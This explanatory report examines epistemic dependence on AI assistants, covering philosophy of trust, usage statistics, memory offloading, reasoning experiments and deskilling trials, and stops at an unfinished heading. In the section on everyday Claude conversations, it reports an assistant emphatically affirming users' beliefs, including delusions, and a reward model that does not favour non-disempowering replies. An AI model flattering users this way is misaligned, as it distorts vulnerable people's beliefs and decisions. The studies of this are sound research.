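# Epistemic dependence on AI systems and the control of shared knowledge infrastructure

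## What it means to depend on an AI system for knowledge

Epistemic dependence means relying on a source for a belief or judgment without having checked the source's reasons, and often without being able to check them. Philosophers use the term mainly for how laypeople rely on experts and experts rely on one another, but it also fits the use of AI assistants. An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that lets people give questions and tasks to a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

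When many people bring their questions to a few AI systems, those systems start to become part of a society's knowledge infrastructure, meaning the systems and institutions it uses to record, find, check and share what it knows. Dependence on them then affects which skills people maintain and which errors they share, as well as what each user believes. Whether this dependence is beneficial depends heavily on how accurate the systems are and what people can still do without them.

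### The patient and the doctor

A doctor examines a patient with an irregular heartbeat and diagnoses premature ventricular contraction, an extra beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The patient believes the diagnosis. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) listed this belief among the many he held without having any evidence for them, and asked whether it was irrational to hold it.

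Hardwig thought a patient is justified in believing a diagnosis if she has good reasons to think that the doctor has good reasons for it. He admits that this is an odd sort of reason. She has evidence that the doctor has carried out the necessary inquiry, but nothing she knows about the doctor counts toward the truth of the diagnosis itself. The case for the diagnosis is exactly as strong after she learns of the doctor's evidence as it was before. If the doctor is repeating a colleague who is repeating a textbook, someone at the end of the chain must actually have the evidence, or the chain supports nothing.

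Hardwig then considers an extreme case in which the patient has not done the inquiry, lacks the competence to do it and might never acquire it, cannot judge the merits of the doctor's evidence, and may not even understand it. He argues that her belief is still rational. A complex culture contains far more relevant evidence than any one person could master, so if it were irrational to believe things without checking the evidence, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

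Kant made thinking for oneself a maxim for avoiding error. Hardwig calls this a romantic ideal and argues that someone who always followed it would end up with crude and untested beliefs. The patient can ask other doctors which cardiologist is good, but she would then be relying on more experts. In his view, she should not read up a little and then make her own diagnosis.

Hardwig leaves the layperson some grounds for refusing to defer to a doctor. The doctor may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for a colleague. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to the doctor's peers, who can test the argument itself and detect any bias. If the best experts disagree, the layperson has to suspend belief or settle the matter on some admittedly nonrational basis. A genuine expert can also be wrong, because Hardwig defines expertise by sustained and systematic inquiry and does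 not require the expert's views to be true.

In Hardwig's argument, a layperson should defer to an expert because the expert's view is more likely to be right than her own, so the argument applies only where that is true. He grants that she cannot defer rationally if she has no way of finding out who the experts are. Whether a user should defer to an AI assistant is therefore partly an empirical question. It depends on how the assistant's answers on a given kind of question compare with what the user would otherwise have come to believe.

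Experts also depend on other people for knowledge. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of its authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the community knows it and no single member does.

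### Reliance without anyone to trust

Part of this account no longer fits when an AI assistant takes the doctor's place. The patient believed the doctor because the doctor had carried out an inquiry and could answer for it.

Following Annette Baier, philosophers often distinguish trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. A climber who relies on a rope may well be furious if it snaps, but the rope has not wronged her, though its manufacturer might have.

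Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, builds on this distinction. Scientists constantly use results that they lack the expertise to check. The prevailing view among philosophers who study scientific collaboration is that this is acceptable because the people who produced the results are accountable for them. Peer review reduces the amount of trust that scientists need, but they still have to trust the reviewers. On this view, using an instrument also means trusting people, just as crossing a bridge means trusting its engineers, because someone understands how the instrument works and takes responsibility for it.

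Some machine-learning systems break this pattern. Their computations are so fast and complex that no one, including their developers, could grasp all the steps that matter. Koskinen calls this essential epistemic opacity, a term she takes from Paul Humphreys. One of her examples is a small, brightly colored printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and his colleagues, that makes image classifiers label a scene a toaster whatever else is in it. The reason it works is not entirely clear. Nobody can take full, informed responsibility for an opaque system, so scientists who rely on one have no one to trust. Koskinen's complaint is that philosophy has no good account of what scientists are doing when they use these systems. She does not conclude that they should stop, since the systems are very useful.

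Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave a reliabilist answer in 2018. They argue that scientists may rely on an opaque process as long as they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The grounds they accept include tests of the program and its output, checks on whether results survive changes in the set-up, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes scientific practice well, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

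The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because people compile the track record. Durán and Formanek themselves require that whatever is used to establish a system's reliability also be reliable, which in practice means that people must run the tests properly and report them honestly. So the reliabilist has moved trust from the system's makers to its testers. For someone who wants to know a drug's side effects, a good record is probably enough to make belief rational, provided that it covers that kind of question and the current version of the system. But Koskinen seems right that a good record does not make anyone answerable for mistakes.

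Koskinen's cases are simulations and image classifiers, but chat assistants produce language, so their output can include an argument or a link for the reader to check. Koskinen accepts Eamon Duede's point that opacity does no harm when a system only suggests a hypothesis and people justify it separately. A user depends on the model until she opens the cited page and reads it, after which she depends on the page's author instead.

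By a stricter standard, even an excellent track record is not enough for knowledge. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) holds that a person knows something only if they can access and reflect on the reasons that justify it. On this account, language models reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established, but cannot offer reflective justification of their own. Hila worries that, at scale, more reliable answers will give people less incentive to understand them, and that people who hold correct beliefs without understanding them will become worse at their professional and civic duties.

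Applied strictly, this standard excludes too much. The patient would not know her diagnosis, and most of the 99 physicists would not know their own result. Koskinen's network of accountable scientists does somewhat better than a bare track record, since somebody in it has the reasons and can make them public, but most of its members would still fail the test as individuals. Other philosophers dispute the standard itself. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) proposes a way in which believing on trust can ground knowledge. Hila's own conditions also leave room for such knowledge, because a person who lacks the reasons for a claim can consistently evaluate the reliability of its source. It seems reasonable to expect someone using an assistant to have some idea of how good the system is on that sort of question, even if she doesn't know why the answer is right.

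### How an assistant produces an answer

Suppose the patient now asks an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her heart tablets. Who stands behind the reply?

Long before she typed anything, the provider (the organisation that trains or operates the model) gathered training data, an enormous quantity of text such as web pages, books and computer code. Millions of people wrote this text, nearly all for some other purpose. The provider then trained the model to predict each next fragment of text from the fragments before it, adjusting the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. At this stage, what the model can produce about ibuprofen reflects both the sound pharmacology and the forum rumours in that text.

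A model in this state continues text but does not dependably answer questions. Post-training, further training that shapes behaviour, changes that. The provider also runs this step, usually with paid raters and written guidelines. People write sample answers or compare rival ones, and automated graders score many more. The provider then adjusts the model to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. A tendency to send the patient to a pharmacist would typically come from post-training.

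The other steps happen when she asks. The assistant's software places a system prompt ahead of her conversation, with instructions on matters such as tone, permitted subjects and available tools. The provider writes this prompt for its own product, and a pharmacy chain that built a service on the same model would write one for its customers. If the product keeps a memory of its users, the software adds notes from earlier conversations, such as the fact that she takes a beta blocker. She supplied this herself, perhaps without thinking of it as a record, but the provider stores it and the provider's software controls when it is used.

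The software may also retrieve web pages. ChatGPT runs searches on finance and health questions to keep its answers current, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Publishers and site owners write the pages, the provider or an outside search company maintains the index, and the assistant's software picks the passages. The model then receives the instructions, notes, passages and question as one long text and generates the reply fragment by fragment.

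Someone could deliberately steer the answer at each of these steps. Even if no one does, site owners are responsible for their pages and a provider can accept responsibility for its product as a whole, but none of them, unlike the doctor, has considered this patient's question and reached a conclusion about it.

### How many people, and for what

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI repeated its figure of more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and added that over 100 million people pay for the product, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists the company's earlier announcements of 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, and more than 900 million a year later. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed it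 had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. All of these figures are OpenAI's own counts.

OpenAI also publishes the most detailed public data on what people ask. Each month it uses an automated classifier to sort a sample of a million messages from adults on its consumer plans. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that in September 2026, practical guidance such as how-to advice and tutoring made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4% and seeking information 20.2%. Writing was down from 34.1% in July 2024. Across all categories, 32.2% of messages concerned work. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) puts coding help at only 4.6%, but the sample leaves out business accounts and OpenAI's separate coding product.

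In 48.3% of these messages, the user asks for guidance or information that they may then believe or act on. This share is only a rough measure of epistemic dependence. It includes requests about recipes and shopping, where a wrong answer usually does little harm and is noticed quickly, and it excludes writing requests, which can put unchecked claims into a document that goes out under the user's own name.

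The category shares are also imprecise. A 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard put information seeking at 24% in mid-2025, while the newer series puts it at 18.3% for June 2025. Both used the same classifier instructions but sampled messages differently, and Search Engine Journal found no full explanation for the gap. A change of two or three points is therefore weak evidence of a change in use.

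OpenAI also says that ChatGPT handles roughly one search-like query for every five at Google. Free Press Journal points out that the company has not explained how it made the comparison. An older outside estimate, by the firm Ahrefs from mid-2025 data, was about 12%. Even the lower figure would make ChatGPT a considerable rival to Google for looking things up.

### Whether assistants are infrastructure

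Power grids and standard book numbers are infrastructure because many other activities build on them, people notice them mainly when they fail, and they set standards that everyone else has to meet. A publisher that ignored book numbers, for example, would struggle to get its books into shops. Having a billion users is not enough to make a product infrastructure.

Other businesses build on ChatGPT. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Moves ChatGPT Toward An Alternative To The Traditional App Store* (2026) describes apps that run inside the assistant and a marketplace where more than 30 partners, including Adobe and Salesforce, can sell to OpenAI's business customers. Other firms send text directly to OpenAI's models from their own software. OpenAI reported that this traffic had passed 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users.

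Invisibility is a poorer match so far, because most people still open an assistant deliberately and know that they are using one. Agents may change this. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, run all the time, flag changes in a user's connected email and calendar without a prompt, and can sign in to websites with the user's permission. Mediasat reports that they are on by default in business workspaces on the Enterprise plan. An employee might not think about an agent that monitors their calendar until it stops working.

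The evidence on standards is even thinner. "Sign in with ChatGPT" lets people use their ChatGPT identity and usage allowance in other companies' apps, and if enough companies adopted it, developers might have little choice but to support it. For now it is only an attempt to become a standard. The initial partners included Devin, Notion and Vercel, and OpenAI had not announced any system for sharing revenue with app developers. It seems fair to call ChatGPT infrastructure for the firms that have built on it, but whether it is infrastructure for anyone else remains an open question.

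### Reliance and over-dependence

Dependence is not a fault in itself. If the answer about ibuprofen is accurate, the patient has gained something useful with little effort. Cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, is at least as old as writing. Over-dependence is reliance that continues when the source is wrong, or that leaves no workable alternative when the source is missing. The patient over-depends on her doctor if she keeps taking tablets that are plainly making her worse, because the doctor prescribed them. She also over-depends, even if her judgment is sound, if her doctor retires and nobody else within reach can treat her.

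Either of these conditions can occur without the other. A careful user may catch every error and still have no other way to do her job during an outage, while someone who owns good reference books may never open them. A more accurate system gives people fewer wrong answers to follow, but also less reason to watch for the remaining errors or keep an alternative in working order.

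## How people hand memory and reasoning to an AI assistant

### Remembering who knows

People relied on one another to remember things long before they could ask a computer. In a couple, one partner might keep track of birthdays while the other knows where the candles are. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed in 1985 that such people share a transactive memory, in which each knows some things in detail and has a rough idea of what the other knows. "You just have to remember who knows it," he explained in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function* (2011).

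People build these directories gradually. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) describes how someone starts with crude guesses based on a stranger's age or sex, then refines them. Partners agree on who will handle what, so whoever pays the bills becomes the source for financial facts. They also learn what each other is good at and notice who heard a piece of news first. *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1995) compares this with linking computers into a network, where someone also has to decide where each new item goes and how to retrieve it.

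To test the idea, Wegner and colleagues asked 59 dating couples to memorize items from seven categories, such as history and television. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger from another couple, and nobody could talk while studying. When nobody was assigned categories, couples remembered 31.4 items between them and pairs of strangers 27.6, a fairly weak difference statistically. When the experimenters told each person which categories to remember, the strangers remembered more (30.1) and the couples fewer (23.8). The couples apparently already had an unspoken division of labor, and the imposed one interfered with it.

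An assistant simplifies the directory of who knows what, since one entry covers nearly every subject. That is convenient, but it leaves out much of what a good directory records about where each source is reliable. Someone who has lived with a partner for years knows that he is reliable about wine but not about history. An assistant's answers sound about equally fluent on both, so the user has less to go on when deciding which subjects to trust it with.

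The philosopher Bryce Huebner has questioned whether computers belong in a transactive memory. He argues that no transaction takes place between the person and the machine, which makes the machine a tool for looking things up. Assistants that store notes about their users weaken this objection a little, though the user and the software never agree on who will remember what.

### The Google effect

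In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on what people remember when they expect a computer to keep the information. The tendency to forget such information became known as the Google effect.

In the first experiment, participants answered easy or difficult trivia questions and then named the colors that words were printed in. People are slower at this when the word is already on their mind. The participants were slower with words such as "Google" and "screen", especially after difficult questions, and the researchers inferred that not knowing an answer makes people think of computers.

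In the second experiment, participants who thought the computer would save a set of trivia statements later recalled fewer of them than participants who thought it would erase them. Telling people to remember the statements made no significant difference. In the third experiment, participants typed in statements and learned after each one whether the computer had saved or erased it. They were better at recognizing the erased ones. In the fourth, the computer put each statement in a folder with a generic name like "facts" or "items", and people remembered the folder more often than the statement.

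The first experiment, which tested whether hard questions bring computers to mind, has not replicated well. Colin Camerer and his colleagues did not get the original result in 2018, when they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. A 2020 attempt that followed recommendations from the original researchers also found no conclusive evidence for the effect. The claim about memory does not depend on this effect.

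The memory result has replicated more successfully. Schooler and Storm reproduced the difference between saved and erased information, but only among participants who had already seen that the computer kept what it saved. The effect therefore looks like a fairly sensible response to a store that has proved dependable. None of these three teams repeated the folder experiment. Gong and Yang's 2024 meta-analysis of 35 studies supports some kind of Google effect, which was stronger in frequent internet users and weaker in people who already knew more.

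These findings may also have little to do with Google. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out that the 2011 experiments did not involve the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect. If so, the Google effect is ordinary transactive memory, in which people rely on a computer as they would on a friend.

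Offloading memory can help too. Storm and Stone found that people who saved one file were better at remembering the material they studied next. But people may stop checking what they saved. When Risko and colleagues secretly altered information that participants had saved, the participants often failed to notice and came to remember the false version.

Unlike a saved file, which starts out as something its owner has read, an assistant's answer is new to the user, and the assistant has often done the reasoning as well.

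### Borrowed answers to reasoning problems

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes a moment's thought. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven problems of this type to study how people reason with an assistant at hand. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans for three experiments, which had 1,372 participants in total. Most participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the survey as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short, confident explanation.

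The first experiment compared 121 people who worked alone with 238 who could use the chatbot. Those with the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they had only a limited ability to tell good answers from bad.

The table shows the percentage of problems participants solved in each experiment. For the second experiment, the two chatbot columns include only people who opened the chat at least twice.

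| Experiment and condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 2, 30 seconds per problem | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence in their answers was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it. In the third experiment, which measured confidence on each problem, confidence did not differ significantly between problems the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. Even so, people were somewhat more likely to be correct when they felt more confident.

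In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered scores in every group, partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer. Yet people with the time limit who used a chatbot that gave correct answers did far better than people who worked alone with no limit. The time limit did not reliably change how well participants distinguished good advice from bad.

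In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right from wrong answers and not simply more suspicious of the chatbot. They still solved fewer problems when the chatbot was wrong (45.5%) than when they worked without it (64.2%). Everyone who got the money also got the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

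People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to do so.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which the person keeps reasoning and uses the tool as an aid. Across the three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong accepted its answer 73.2% of the time, which counts as surrender. They rejected it and solved the problem 19.7% of the time, which counts as offloading. In the remaining cases, they rejected it but still got the problem wrong.

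This measure probably overstates how much judgment people gave up. The experimenters did not observe anyone's thinking, so a participant who considered the problem carefully and still accepted the wrong answer would count as having surrendered. More importantly, the chatbot gave the same wrong answers that tempt people working alone, who got more than half of the problems wrong in the first experiment. Many of those who accepted "10 cents" from the chatbot would have written it anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did. Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points across all the problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong. People opened it on only about half of those problems, and if it affected only those, accuracy on them fell by about 27 points. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the 80% rate at which people accepted wrong answers.

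### Whether following a reliable source is an error

The participants also had little reason to expect a trick. Someone who has found ChatGPT dependable on short puzzles has some grounds for accepting its next answer, just as Hardwig's patient has grounds for accepting her doctor's diagnosis. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is statistically better than the person.

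A small formula shows when it pays. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right and *h* the chance that the person would be right alone. She follows the AI with probability *r* when it is right and *w* when it is wrong, and whenever she rejects its answer she falls back on her own. Her chance of being right is then

*a*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*h*.

When the AI is right, she succeeds by following it, or by rejecting it and working out the answer herself. When it is wrong, she succeeds only if she rejects it and then gets the answer on her own. Setting the expression equal to *h* and solving for *a* gives the accuracy above which using the AI helps her:

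*a* = *wh* / [*wh* + *r*(1 − *h*)].

With the figures from the first experiment (*h* = 0.458, *r* = 0.927 and *w* = 0.798), the threshold is about 0.42. These participants would therefore gain from consulting an AI that was wrong more often than right, even though they accept four-fifths of its mistakes. The threshold is slightly below their own accuracy because they reject wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones. For someone who could not tell right answers from wrong ones, *r* would equal *w* and the threshold would be exactly *h*. That person should use the AI when it is more accurate than they are, which is Hardwig's condition for deferring to an expert.

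In the raw results, people also did better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than they did alone, averaging just over 51% (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%) compared with 45.8%.

For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same follow rates give an accuracy of about 92%, twice what the participants achieved by themselves. But someone who accepted every answer would score 95%. The participants' level of scrutiny would therefore lower accuracy by about three points, because they would reject more right answers than they would fix wrong ones. On these figures, their scrutiny helps only while the AI is right less than about 70% of the time. Simply telling users to be more skeptical is thus a doubtful remedy, because general suspicion lowers *r* along with *w*. Users do better when they reject the wrong answers in particular, as the people with incentives and feedback did.

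These calculations are illustrative. The formula assumes that a person's own accuracy is the same on every question, whatever the AI says. As a check, if people in the first experiment were as accurate as the unaided group whenever they left the chat closed, the formula predicts that they would solve 73.1% of the problems where the chatbot was right and 26.5% of those where it was wrong. The actual figures were 71.0% and 31.5%. The prediction for wrong answers is too low partly because the people who reject them are better than average at the problems. Across all three experiments, those who rejected a wrong answer went on to find the right one about 73% of the time.

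The follow rates might also change with a more accurate AI. The user loses little by following the AI if it fails mostly on problems she would have got wrong anyway, but she loses more than the formula implies if it fails on questions she would easily have got right. The formula also counts every mistake equally, whether it is a wrong dose of heart medicine or a wrong price for a ball.

So following a usually reliable source is not an error in itself, but the user has to know roughly how reliable the source is on this kind of question. The confidence results suggest that people keep poor track of this, since participants whose chatbot misled them more often were not significantly less sure of themselves. Immediate feedback may help, but the patient who asks an assistant about ibuprofen doesn't get any, and she may never find out if the answer was wrong. Reliance can also reduce her own accuracy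 over time, which would make the AI look better by comparison even if it had not improved.

### What people ask for in ordinary use

Evidence from ordinary conversations is less direct than evidence from laboratory experiments, because nobody plants wrong answers in them to see how users respond. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two are at outside research institutions.

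The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could leave a person with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that do not reflect their own values. This potential does not always lead to harm. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains her illness to her also has it, and may use it entirely for her good.

The potential for distortion falls into three categories. Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant might mislead someone about the facts. Severe cases include confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. Value judgment distortion potential arises when people delegate moral judgments, such as whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential arises when people hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner during a breakup.

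Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in the other two categories were less common, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

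These conversations differed from the reasoning experiments. The assistant emphatically agreed with something the user already believed more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did, and the user then returned with a larger claim for it to confirm. It most often risked distorting the user's view of what another person thought or felt. In the action category, people asked for complete messages to send to partners or relatives and appeared to use them word for word. Most of these users actively sought a verdict or a script, and few pushed back. The formula for reliance is little help here because it is hard to measure how often an assistant is right about questions such as whether a user's boyfriend loves her.

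The classifiers also found signs that some of the potential had led to actual distortion. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had taken an action they seemed to regret, and some said of a message they had sent, "it wasn't me". The classifiers found no such signs for value judgments. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so, and the method examines each conversation separately.

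These rates are imprecise. The main classifier was itself a Claude model, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That agreement is good enough to show broad patterns, but these events are so rare that even a few false positives could noticeably change the totals. The results also may not apply to other assistants, which attract different users and respond differently. The team published its classification prompts so that other providers could run the same analysis.

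The researchers looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Part of the rise came from people discussing riskier subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise could also reflect a change in who gives feedback. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users should complain about them less, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of the sample.

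User approval of these interactions was above average in all three categories. It was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, which most of them still held, but well below average where they had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it. A thumbs up therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the assistant misled someone, because people who don't realize they were misled have no reason to complain.

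Providers use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and selected the one the model scored highest. Choosing from more replies should have made the model's preferences show more strongly, but the share of disempowering answers changed little. Although the model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, on these prompts it did not steer the selection away from answers that took over the user's judgment.

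## What people can still do when the assistant is removed

Researchers have to take the assistant away to find out how relying on it affects people's own abilities. In the usual experiment, they randomly assign people to practice with or without AI, then test everyone unaided on the same problems. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, so a gap on the final test probably comes from how they practiced.

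Scores during practice cannot establish what people can still do without the assistant. Psychologists distinguish performance (how well someone does while practicing) from learning (what they can still do later and under different conditions). Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that either can improve without the other.

People may score poorly on the unaided test because they lost a skill they used to have, or because they never acquired it, since the AI did the work they would have learned from. Both count as deskilling. But they may also be as capable as ever and give up sooner. In that case they may only need a reason to try, whereas people who never learned the skill need teaching. To show that people lost a skill, researchers also need to know what they could do before they used the AI.

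### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in the United States. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

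Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a measure of persistence. The table shows the percentages of test problems that each group solved and skipped.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
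| 2, fractions | 585 | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skip rates in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

The large gap in the first experiment is unreliable. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to keep only people who could handle basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this filter by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the filter removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group probably kept most of its own. If all 49 had been kept and had failed every test problem, both groups would have scored about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but the first experiment still can't establish the effect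 by itself.

The second experiment fixed this problem. Everyone began with three easy problems without AI, and the researchers used the results to exclude about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared before the test, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension questions and found a 13-point gap, though in a much smaller sample.

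Giving up on problems could explain at most about half of the lower scores. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in all three experiments the difference in skip rates is roughly half the difference in solve rates. The share is smaller if people skipped problems they would have got wrong anyway.

The other half is probably not lost skill either, since people don't forget fractions in 13 minutes. The control group had just worked through a series of similar problems by hand, one of which appeared again on the test, while many people in the AI group had hardly practiced. Practice usually helps, so the control group may have improved while the AI group stayed where it was.

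In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so comparing those who asked for answers with those who asked for hints cannot establish that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe. Liu and colleagues say that this comparison is not necessarily causal. People who ignored the assistant worked alone, as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start. People who asked for answers may likewise have been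 less motivated from the beginning.

They suggest two reasons why people might give up. Unaided work may feel slower and harder after a person has watched an AI finish a task in seconds. People who never struggle through a problem may also not find out what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either explanation. They also cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day, because the test came immediately after practice. It may also be sensible to skip a fraction problem when a correct answer earns nothing, whereas a student in an exam has much more reason to try.

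### Learning something new

Most of the evidence on failing to learn a skill comes from students and beginners. In the fall of 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's mathematics. Some students practiced with a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT, while a control group used only textbooks and notes. The students with the chatbot did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, but scored 17% lower on the exam that followed, which they took without it.

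Professionals learning something unfamiliar can have the same trouble. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied software engineers who had used Python for over a year but did not know Trio, a Python library. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, there were 52 participants, most of them junior. They spent up to 35 minutes building two features with Trio, some with an AI assistant that could write the code and some without, and then all took a quiz without it. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%.

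The AI group learned less and finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing queries. The widest gap on the quiz was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. People without AI had run into more errors during the task, and Anthropic suggests that fixing those errors taught them to debug. This fits an older idea in psychology called desirable difficulties. Practice that feels harder, because the learner has to recall things and correct mistakes, often leads to learning that lasts longer.

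Engineers in the AI group who delegated all of the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, and those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, close to the average for the group without AI. The highest average, 86%, came from engineers who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood it. But that subgroup had only two people, and the largest had seven. The subgroups are far too small to support advice about how to use an assistant, especially since the engineers chose their own approach.

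Other trials reviewed by Fan give mixed results. In one with 120 participants, Barcaui found that people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test 45 days later, which suggests that the harm can last well beyond the practice session. In another trial, with 117 participants, those who had ChatGPT's help with an essay wrote better essays than those who did not, but the researchers detected no difference in how much the two groups learned. In a supervised trial with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. It was mainly participants who had asked the assistant to explain concepts who gained, while those who had it write text lost their gains once it was removed.

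So an assistant can help people learn as well as hinder them. *Your brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a study of essay writing, is more pessimistic. It describes "cognitive debt" building up as people keep using the AI, rely on it more and make less effort. But Liu and colleagues list it among the studies limited by small samples, and it adds little to the larger trials.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

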